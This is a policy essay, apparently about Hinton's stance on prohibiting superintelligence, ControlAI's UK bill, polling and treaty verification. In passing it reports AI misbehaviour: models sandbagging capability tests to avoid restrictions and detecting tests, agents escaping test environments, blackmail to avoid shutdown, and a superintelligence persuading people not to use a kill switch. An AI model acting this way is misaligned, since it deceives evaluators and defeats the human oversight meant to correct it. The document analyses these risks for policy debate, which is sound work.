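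Similar estimates from experts would also not be enough to count as agreement. An earlier paper on the same expert panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if every expert settled on the same central estimate, they could all still be very unsure of it.

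Lawmakers can choose experts who support their views. In a House of Lords exchange in February 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief (2026), a minister mentioned experts who expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. Another peer answered that most experts expect artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". To apply the October condition, governments will need to name a body whose judgement they will accept.

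The nearest existing model is the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The report drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated the members of its advisory panel. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had signed the October statement, but the report does not endorse a ban. It says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly" because experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

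The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls alignment an open scientific problem, and finds too little evidence to determine whether today's worrying behaviour would grow into a loss of control. This is hard to determine partly because leading models can often detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A model may therefore appear safe in a test only because it recognised the test.

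More recently, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded existing studies on whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure, cover enough of it, and apply outside the laboratory. It found that the evidence gives loss of control only "weak plausibility", and attributed this to immature tests rather than low risk. Opponents of a ban could fairly point out how thin the evidence of danger is, but that would not satisfy the October condition, which puts the burden on those who want to build superintelligence and requires agreement that it is safe.

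*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends studying whether AI systems can undermine human control and how often they try to, including by copying themselves or resisting shutdown. Scientists have only recently agreed on these research questions, so a consensus on the answers is probably years away.

### Can anyone show that it is safe before building it?

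Dean Ball paraphrased the safety condition as "until proven safe" and did not see how existing research could proceed under it. He objected that the rule is circular, because scientists need evidence before they can agree, the best evidence comes from building and testing the system, and the ban forbids building it. The ban would therefore either never end or require an exemption for somebody, which Ball expected to go to governments.

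Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised that Ball objected to the clause more than he would have to a permanent ban. In the exchange that Zvi quotes, Kokotajlo guessed that the drafters meant the clause as a compromise to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball. Zvi agreed, and doubted that Ball would have stayed silent about a plain "never". Kokotajlo is probably right about the drafters' motives, but his guess doesn't answer the objection, because the compromise gives Ball nothing if nobody can ever meet its terms.

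Others have made the same complaint more bluntly. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that the statement "functionally encodes a permanent ban". One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few technologies met them before people started using them. But some AI developers, unlike the inventors of the mobile phone, warn that their technology might kill everyone, so it is reasonable to ask for more assurance.

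Two of Ball's critics responded to the circularity differently. One, whom Zvi calls Simeon, said that developers can prove safety before building. The other, Zvi himself, didn't believe that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He argued that for most technologies, people reduce the risk to an acceptable level and then go ahead, because not building also has drawbacks.

Zvi's answer is more convincing, and it fits the October statement, which requires consensus rather than proof. Scientists agree on many things that nobody has strictly proved. Ball's paraphrase was not unfair, though, since the Future of Life Institute used "proven safe" when describing its own poll.

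If safety is a matter of degree, developers can build up evidence in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early work on "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is very unlikely to undermine the controls on it. A developer could make such a case for a system slightly stronger than today's, let outsiders try to break it, and then repeat this with a stronger system. The October statement would prohibit only the development of superintelligence, so most of these steps would be legal during the ban.

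This works only if results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. A system might accept correction while people can still force it to, then stop once they can't. Years of good results would then be misleading. No earlier test can completely rule this out, so scientists who approved the final step would be accepting an estimated risk rather than certifying that there was none. Ball is right that the condition can't be met with certainty, but that doesn't mean it can't be met at all.

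ControlAI's draft avoids the circularity because it sets no condition for lifting the ban. By his own account, Ball should object to it less than to the October statement. But his concern about research applies more strongly to the draft, because it also restricts the precursors that researchers would need to study.

### What would count as public buy-in?

Public consent is no easier to define. The October statement doesn't specify which country's public must agree, how large a majority counts as "strong", or whether a poll is enough. It doesn't exclude support that companies have paid to create. Kokotajlo recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let it build AGI.

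The main evidence from the time of the launch is the institute's own poll. Bryson Gillette, a consultancy, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is very close to the October definition. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

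The 64% and the 5% are answers to the same question, about whether and how superhuman AI should be developed. The 73% comes from a separate question about approaches to development:

- The 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- The 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after someone confirms that it can be made safe and controllable.
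- The 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

In the launch release, Hardin described the 64% as people who wanted to wait for scientific agreement. But 30% of all respondents said that superhuman AI should never be developed, so only about 34% would wait for safety. Both groups would support a ban today, so the 64% is a fair measure of current support, but they would disagree about lifting it. If scientists declared superintelligence safe, the 34% might join the 16% who already accept its development, for a total of about half the public. Adding the 16% whom the institute classed as ambiguous would raise that to about two-thirds. Strong buy-in is possible on these figures, but a large minority would still object.

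In a poll on 10 and 11 June 2026, support for a temporary ban depended heavily on the alternative offered in the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents chose between pairs of policies, including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. They preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

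That ban is much wider than the October prohibition because it would stop all more powerful systems, not only superintelligence, so the 21% understates support for what Hinton signed. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. This is closer to the October sentence, but respondents were offered no alternative policy, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they see it alone. The answers suggest that most American voters want superintelligence allowed only if it is safe, and that many would accept strict standards as a way to impose that condition.

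### Do 95% of Americans oppose a race?

Tegmark's 95% is everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible", including people who are content for companies to continue.

Hardin described the 5% as supporters of the "current status quo of unregulated development". Respondents could also say that companies should develop the technology through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. For superhuman AI, 16% chose one of these two permissive answers. Excluding the ambiguous group as well leaves 64% of respondents clearly against development under present conditions.

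Answers to another question are even less consistent with the 95% figure. When the pollsters asked about "unrestricted development" as a separate proposal, 39% of people who scored low on a test of AI knowledge supported it. This group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone amount to about 6% of all adults. Support was also 39% among daily users of AI and 52% among people who work in AI.

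Those answers also need care because respondents could support several proposals at once. AI workers gave even more support to heavily regulated development than to unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% also wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. The match with the other 64% is a coincidence. Tegmark could have cited the striking result, supported by his own data, that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building superintelligence now.

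Both polls are American, so neither measures opinion in the UK, where the ControlAI bill would apply. The bill does not require a poll. Its only test of public consent is a vote in Parliament, which British voters could influence mainly at general elections, when they would also be weighing each party's policies on issues such as taxes and hospitals.

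## Who is asked to act, and could one country's ban work?

The signatories of the October 2025 statement asked for a prohibition without naming a government to impose it. The bill that Hinton supported in September 2026 is for the British Parliament alone to pass, and it would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. The government has refused to back it, and MPs probably had not debated it by early December. Even if it became law, it could not stop anyone from building a superintelligence in another country.

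If a call for a ban doesn't say who should act, every government can agree with it and wait for the others to go first. ControlAI asked a single government, Britain's, to go first and got an answer within two days. The choice of Britain was ControlAI's and Sobel's, since Hinton's own two sentences don't say who should act.

### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

Under section 32 of the draft on ControlAI's website, the home secretary "must seek to secure" an international agreement whose main purpose is a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence. The agreement should include:

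- a ban that binds every party
- monitoring and restriction of precursors
- inspection and enforcement strong enough to give reasonable assurance that the parties comply
- a way for other states to join later
- measures to persuade or pressure states that stay outside.

This is a duty to try, so a minister who negotiated seriously and failed would have obeyed it. Other duties are easier to check. Section 33 would require the home secretary to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting with other countries in each half of the year. Section 35 would require an annual report to Parliament, the first of which must set out the government's negotiating objectives. A reluctant government could do both and get no further, but it would at least have to publish what it was asking for.

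Section 33 names only the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The home secretary could choose to approach others. China is the most important omission, because it has leading AI developers of its own and a worldwide ban would have little effect without it.

The draft bill's definition of superintelligence would also be hard to use in an international negotiation. Section 3 covers systems that can seriously damage "the security of the United Kingdom", and section 32 uses the same definition. Read literally, the bill would have Britain ask the world to ban AI that threatens British security. Other governments would want their own security protected too, so the negotiators would need a different definition.

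### Where the offences stop

Section 38 limits the offences to activities in the UK. An activity counts as taking place there if a "substantial part" of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens in the UK. People abroad can still commit an offence by directing or materially influencing work in the UK. To decide whether they did, a court may consider who approved the funding, assigned the staff or had the power to end the project.

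| Situation | Likely result under section 38 |
|---|---|
| Researchers in London design and run a training project on machines in Texas | Covered, because much of the technical work happens in the UK |
| An executive in California directs the London team | Covered, because she controls work in the UK |
| A company moves its researchers and machines abroad and keeps a sales office in London | Not covered |
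| A London investor funds a laboratory that works entirely abroad | Probably not covered, unless the investor is also helping to run the project |
| A customer in Manchester runs a foreign-built superintelligence in a British data centre | The customer is covered if acting intentionally; the foreign company's development work is not |

A company could not escape the ban by moving only its computers. Without the ban, researchers at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could work there on a superintelligence using computers elsewhere. This weakens the claim by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, that a lack of energy and data centres already amounts to a ban.

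A company that moved everything abroad would be beyond the law's reach. The drafters evidently expected some dangerous work to happen abroad, because the emergency plans in section 34 must cover a superintelligence developed outside the UK. The plans would have to explain how the government and critical infrastructure would keep running.

### What happened to the bill?

The government had described the danger in similar terms the day before Sobel introduced his bill. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described incidents over the summer in which AI agents had broken out of a test environment and reached real computer systems. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. He warned of a significant risk to national security if AI abilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them.

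Narayan concluded that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented these incidents. If he is right, narrower measures look sensible. He listed several, including £115 million for research on AI biosecurity and for a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. But his evidence concerned present systems, and the same precautions might not contain an agent that plans better than the people guarding it.

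Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. The government said the same day that a ban was not the "right approach", but Figueiredo reported that it was still exploring action against particular national security risks.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. They also asked him to pursue an international agreement when Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from several parties and included John McDonnell, on the left of Labour, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

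The letter shows that support for the bill is broad but not large. Its 70 signatories make up roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses. Forcing an end to a Friday debate takes the votes of 100 MPs, and some of the signatories are peers, who cannot vote in the Commons.

On the day of the letter, Goldsmith also asked the government in writing whether it was discussing international regulation of superintelligence with other countries. Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He mentioned both sharing information about risks and Britain's chairmanship of an international network that evaluates advanced AI, but he did not mention a treaty. Five days earlier, in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) had written that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions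 under consideration". That wording doesn't rule out a ban, but it doesn't commit the government to any action.

The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. It is unclear what happened that day, but MPs probably did not debate the bill. On 19 November, Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI systems, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. This evidence is indirect, and Lake had a reason to stress that his debate was new, but Ten Minute Rule bills usually get no second reading debate.

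If that is what happened, Sobel can choose another Friday for the bill, which lapses if it hasn't passed by the end of the session. Lake's debate could not change the law either. He planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". Those requests are closer to the campaign text that 125 lawmakers had signed by May than to Sobel's full bill.

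### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham changed the government's tone on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

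He proposed four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

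Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The announcement mentions neither a ban nor Sobel's bill.

The first guardrail is closer to Hinton's September statement than the government's refusal of the bill suggests. If governments enforced it strictly, nobody could build a superintelligence that people couldn't control, which is the kind Hinton warned about. But Hinton wanted scientists to agree before development begins, while Burnham's plan would let companies continue as experts check their work. Burnham's announcement also gives no penalty for a company that continues after the experts object.

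Byrne questioned whether companies would cooperate, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading laboratories, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. Their concern is evidence of the danger, but it doesn't show that they would stop if a rival continued, which is the situation a binding rule is meant to prevent.

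### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the act would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. ControlAI's draft leaves enforcement to the home secretary instead of creating a new department.

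The American bill would set a maximum prison sentence of 20 years, compared with life under the British one. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, from Global News, reports that the American sentence is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits Sanders and Casar's case, since a private company may not build a nuclear weapon however good its safety procedures are.

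An American ban would achieve far more than a British one because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, but it is unlikely to pass. Before the bill's launch, Pinsent Masons pointed out that it conflicted with the Trump administration's policy of promoting AI and that Republicans held a majority in Congress. The bill had not become law by early December.

Hinton is not known to have endorsed the American bill. His September statement supported a different bill and came out more than two weeks before the American one was launched. Signing the October 2025 statement wasn't an endorsement either, because that statement called for a prohibition that could end, while Sanders and Casar propose a permanent one. He might well still support their aim.

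### Would the work move abroad?

Critics of a national ban argue that companies would move abroad, taking jobs and tax revenue with them and leaving the danger unchanged. They also argue that rivals who never worked in Britain would continue and gain an advantage. Dean Ball made the second objection to the October statement when he argued that a ban must hold worldwide.

A ban in one country might achieve little. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of building a superintelligence during some period. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a British ban stopped one of them completely, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. It would fall by less if the company's researchers joined the other four, and it would not fall if the whole company moved abroad. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but stopping one company would remove most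 of the risk only if that company were more likely to succeed than all the others combined.

How much Britain would lose by staying out of the race to build superintelligence depends on whether anyone can control it. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. If he is right, Britain would lose nothing by staying out, because the winner would gain nothing. But if someone can control it, the winner would gain enormous power and could use it against countries that stayed out. Hinton's September statement doesn't settle the question, because he said only that scientists had not agreed on it.

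Sobel's argument that superintelligence would threaten its own builder does not apply to the precursors, though. An AI agent that is very good at hacking but takes orders would be valuable to a government, and Britain's ban would restrict work on it long before the agent became uncontrollable. The restrictions bind the Crown, so British intelligence agencies would have to obey them while foreign agencies would not. This is the most serious drawback of acting alone, but the drafters could reduce it by allowing licensed defensive research.

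### A ban as a first step

ControlAI's page on the draft bill describes a British ban as "a first step toward an international agreement", and the group is working with lawmakers in other countries on similar bans. Sobel admits that his bill may not deliver such an agreement on its own. He argues that it would force the government to confront the threat, and that Britain has unusual influence because it hosted the Bletchley Park summit and founded the first AI Security Institute.

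National bans have sometimes helped start international ones. Belgium banned anti-personnel landmines in 1995, and more than 120 countries signed a treaty against them two years later. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty could still save many lives because each country that stopped laying mines made its own fields safer. By contrast, a superintelligence ban without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies able to build superintelligence.

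Parliament could also delay bringing the main offence into force until the United States had passed an equivalent law, just as many treaties take effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified them. This would answer much of the worry about rivals, but Britain would still be waiting for others, as it is now. Section 40 of the draft instead brings the Act into force three months after it becomes law, whatever other countries do. That would make British negotiators more credible, since they could ask others to copy a law Britain had already passed. It would also leave them with less to offer, because Britain would have made its main concession before the talks began.

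As G20 president, Britain sets the agenda and has a chance to raise the subject with both Washington and Beijing. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot pass binding law, so a Manchester Compact would probably be a political promise. The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham seem to have anticipated this. Stan quotes them asking for "a coalition of the willing", which could begin with a few countries before every G20 member agreed.

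Burnham and Sobel are closer on diplomacy than on domestic law. Both want Britain to use the presidency to seek an international agreement, and Narayan had told Parliament of the risks from AI that "no country can address them alone". That is a good reason to seek a treaty, but it is a weak argument against the bill because Part 5 would require ministers to seek one. The government could accept Part 5 and drop the domestic ban, which would give MPs a way to check whether Burnham's talks were making progress.

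### What would a treaty have to verify?

A government that stopped its own companies from developing superintelligence would want proof that other governments had done the same. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, governments would get that proof mainly through controls on AI chips. They would track the chips, keep large groups of them at monitored sites and check what they were used for. The plan focuses on chips because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and because a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

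The plan's limit of 16 top-end chips outside a monitored site shows how this could work. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for a leading chip in 2025, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, the plan's upper limit for training. To reach that total in a month, a secret project would need almost 1,000 chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

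Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it straight away. But they said that advances in AI abilities or training methods could make it less effective, and that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

The first weakness is that the plan limits the number of calculations, but better methods could need fewer. If a new method needed only a tenth as many for the same result, 16 hidden chips could do in six months what previously took five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits, which would bring more ordinary computing under inspection. The plan therefore also restricts research into better methods. But a few people doing this research are much harder to detect than a data centre, so inspectors would have to depend more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services.

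That problem has probably grown since Scher and colleagues wrote. In the letter Burnham read to MPs, the AI Security Institute reported that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Faster progress in training methods would make a limit on calculations go out of date sooner.

The second weakness limits what Britain can do, since the agreement would begin with the United States and China. Britain could still help make inspections credible. The AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The inspections in ControlAI's draft could give the institute practice testing models that companies would prefer to keep private. However, section 25 lets the home secretary disclose only general conclusions from those tests, to stop developers from learning how the tests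 work. A rival government would probably want to see more before agreeing to stop its own companies, so the treaty would need inspectors whom both sides trusted with the details.

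## How did Hinton's own position on a ban change?

In 2023 Hinton thought a pause in AI development was unrealistic and wanted developers to put far more into safety instead. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Since then he has endorsed bans that other people drafted, but in interviews he has mostly asked for slower development, outside inspectors and regulation. His estimate of the danger changed little over those years, but by autumn 2026 he said people had only a year or two left to act.

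### 2023 to mid-2025: "it's not going to happen"

Hinton still worked at Google when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, and he did not sign it. When he resigned, he told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left.

That can't have been his only reason, because he still rejected a pause once he was free to speak. He told CNN that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't". He also thought the benefits were too large to give up. In a tweet on 5 May 2023, quoted by Fortune, he wrote that people should continue to develop AI but put comparable resources into making it safe.

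At the end of that month he signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. It included no remedy, so Hinton could sign it and still think a pause was hopeless.

He was just as fatalistic in several undated interviews. He told The New Yorker that it was "not unreasonable" to wish AI would go away, "but it's not going to happen", because AI is so useful. In IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, he said that slowing AI down wasn't feasible and that the main point was to work out how to make it benevolent. On the podcast One Decision, he saw no chance of stopping AI development and called a benevolent superintelligence "the only hope".

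In these remarks Hinton was predicting what people would do. He did not object to bans in principle. He told IT World Canada that the most important regulation would be a rule against open-sourcing big models, which means releasing them for anyone to download and modify. He compared this to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain.

In May 2024 Hinton came closer to a conditional prohibition when he, Bengio and others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. The paper called for governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems, and to halt development if a system showed worrying abilities, until adequate protections were ready. Governments would halt development only in response to such abilities, whereas the October 2025 signatories wanted a prohibition from the start, until there was evidence of safety.

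### Why he thinks people could lose control

Hinton's argument starts from how an AI agent pursues a goal:

1. People give the agent a goal, and it works out smaller goals, or subgoals, that will help it get there.
2. Some subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining more control, help with almost any goal.
3. Nobody chose these subgoals, so they can be harmful even when the original goal was harmless.
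4. If the agent is much more intelligent than people, they cannot reliably stop it from acting on them.
5. People are therefore safe only if the agent cares about them more than about its task.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarised an example Hinton gave to The Atlantic on 24 September 2026. In the example, an AI is told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent agent might decide that getting rid of people is the best way, but a "really smart" one would realise that whoever set the goal wanted a better world for people to live in.

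A system can understand what people want without wanting it too, so the example is less reassuring about very intelligent systems than it sounds. Hinton said the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being. Even a "very benevolent" superintelligence, which would push people aside only when its mission required it, would often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

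Hinton relies on comparisons to support the claim that people could not stop such a system. He told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that people would be like three-year-olds beside it, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). He knows of one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and he based his best-known proposal on it. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported in August 2025 that he wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" to counter its drive to "get more control".

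Critics can most easily dispute whether real systems will seek survival and control strongly enough to matter. Hinton often cites safety tests in which models tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Williams (2025) noted in a July CNBC article, *If AI attempts to take over world*, that Anthropic's researchers deliberately provoke such misbehaviour as part of making their models safer. The tests therefore show that a model can resist shutdown, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use. In a July 2025 interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton used the blackmail cases to argue against the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who is more optimistic than he is.

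If Hinton's argument is sound, nobody should build a superintelligence before someone knows how to make it care about people. The argument gives no reason to forbid building one after that, so it supports a conditional ban better than a permanent one.

### October 2025 to August 2026

Two months after signing the October statement, Hinton was still recommending that researchers work on maternal instincts for AI, in an interview published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). This fits well with his support for a prohibition, which would give researchers time to find out whether such instincts are possible. Success would help to meet the condition for lifting the prohibition.

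Hinton also continued to call for regulation in 2026. He told the Digital World Conference in Geneva by video link that AI needed strict rules and that it was unclear whether people could coexist with superintelligence. According to Black Belt News Network (2026), he complained about huge investments in persuading the public that regulating AI slows progress.

ControlAI makes a more explicit demand in a short statement for its Canadian campaign, which asks Canada to seek a "trust but verify" international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. An online tracker of AI governance documents lists Hinton among the expert endorsers, together with Stuart Russell, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Krueger. The parliamentary signatories include Liberal, Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs and several senators.

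The tracker dates the statement only to 2026, so Hinton may have endorsed it before or after he supported the UK bill. The tracker is also weaker evidence than a page from ControlAI itself would be. If the listing is right, though, Hinton has backed a statement whose demand for a worldwide prohibition mentions neither scientific consensus nor public buy-in. ControlAI's two campaigns also complement each other, because critics of the UK bill say a ban in one country would only move the work abroad.

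### What he asked for in autumn 2026

Hinton spoke in public far more often after the September call than before it, and he asked for different things on different occasions.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | What he asked for or supported | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Statement supporting ControlAI's bill | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety | Ban, through the bill |
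| 14 September | ABC Radio, Australia | Slower development, and no AI smarter than people until someone can control it | Slowdown |
| 16 September | US Senate briefing | Safety measures from Congress, perhaps within a year | Regulation |
| Same week | CNN | Independent experts inside AI companies | Regulation |
| 24 September | The Atlantic | Independent evaluators required by government | Regulation |
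| 28 September | Paper on automated AI research | Government preparation for an "intelligence explosion" | Preparation and oversight |
| 13 October | Open letter | An international body for containment standards | Institution |
| Mid-November | Channel 4 News | More work on how to live with superintelligence | Research, and probably a slowdown |

On ABC Radio, Hinton responded to an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published two days earlier. Amodei proposed to let outside evaluators into his company, then to agree with other leading companies on limits to how fast AI abilities advance, and finally to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Wood reported that Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible. Hinton also repeated his judgement from the week before that it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people until someone has worked out how to control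 them.

Ten days later, after OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, Hinton told The Atlantic that this was better than nothing but not good enough. He wanted government to make sure that independent evaluators test AI models.

Bernie Sanders convened the private Senate briefing, which was open to both parties. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed Hinton as a speaker with Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He later said the senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines, a comparison Tegmark had also used to defend the October statement. Because the briefing was private, it is unclear whether Hinton also argued for a ban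 there. A week later, Sanders unveiled his own bill, which included a permanent ban.

The day before the briefing, Senator John Kennedy tried to rush through a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it with a single objection, asking whether every search engine would need an off switch. CNN asked Hinton about the idea that week, and he said a "kill switch" would not work in the long run, The News International reported.

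ZN.UA's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, gives his reason for doubting the emergency switch. A superintelligence could persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it, without having to disable any equipment or break any lock. Hinton's concern predates the bill, since he had already told CNBC in 2025 that AI would become increasingly good at persuasion and that people might not be ready for it.

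On CNN he instead favored requiring leading companies to let independent experts check the safety of their models. He said the public now depends too heavily on whistleblowers, who report problems only after an incident. He added that somebody inside the laboratories must be able to report it if "packs" of uncontrolled AI systems start conspiring to break into other companies.

The September paper came from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Its more than 20 authors included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that their main concern was that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would build successively better AI systems and years of progress might take months or less.

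As evidence, the paper cited figures from Anthropic showing that the share of the company's research and development done by AI with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It also cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. The paper urged governments to prepare before an explosion begins, because afterwards "the window for action may close". ControlAI's bill proposes a much harsher remedy for the same danger, making automated AI research a crime. Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have signed a paper proposing that.

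The October letter addressed an existing problem. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record each containment failure. Such a body would not stop anyone from building a more capable model, but a public record of failures would give scientists much better evidence of how well developers control their current models.

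### Do these requests fit together?

Most of Hinton's proposals are compatible if one separates present systems from superintelligence. He wants companies to contain the agents they have, let outsiders inspect them and move more slowly. He also thinks nobody should build a superintelligence until scientists know how to control it. A government would need inspectors for both, because it couldn't enforce a ban without knowing what the laboratories were doing.

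Hinton's doubt about the kill switch also strengthens the case for a ban, because if people can't count on switching a superintelligence off, they have to determine whether it is safe before it exists. But this doubt puts him at odds with ControlAI on tactics, since the group also campaigned for an amendment giving British ministers emergency shutdown powers. Those powers could still be useful against current AI agents, which are far less persuasive than the system Hinton had in mind.

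Hinton's remarks to The Atlantic are harder to reconcile with a ban. Seventeen days earlier, he had supported a bill with life sentences for developing superintelligence, but he told the magazine that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. "The whole point of regulation is not to stop people developing things," he said, or to stop them getting rich by it.

Hinton may have used the steering wheel comparison to mean that AI companies should be free to develop AI in any direction except towards superintelligence. The October statement fits that reading because it doesn't seek to restrict other AI. ControlAI's bill fits less well because it would also restrict precursors, including general research that makes a model better at hacking.

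The bill also conflicts with the solution he has recommended since 2025, which is to build a superintelligence with maternal instincts. Such a system would be able to overpower people but would choose not to. The draft's definition covers any system with that ability, so anyone who built one in Britain could go to prison for life. Hinton could answer that nobody knows how to build one yet and that Parliament can change the law when somebody does. But his proposal gives him a strong reason to want the bill to include a condition for lifting the ban.

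Hinton has also been consistently more cautious in his own words than in the texts he has supported. The Future of Life Institute wrote the prohibition he signed in October 2025, and ControlAI wrote the others. In his reported interviews after 7 September, he called it foolish to build superintelligence too early but did not repeat the demand for a law against it. He seems to accept a ban as one way to prevent reckless development, but to care more about preventing it than about the legal means.

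### His odds and his timing

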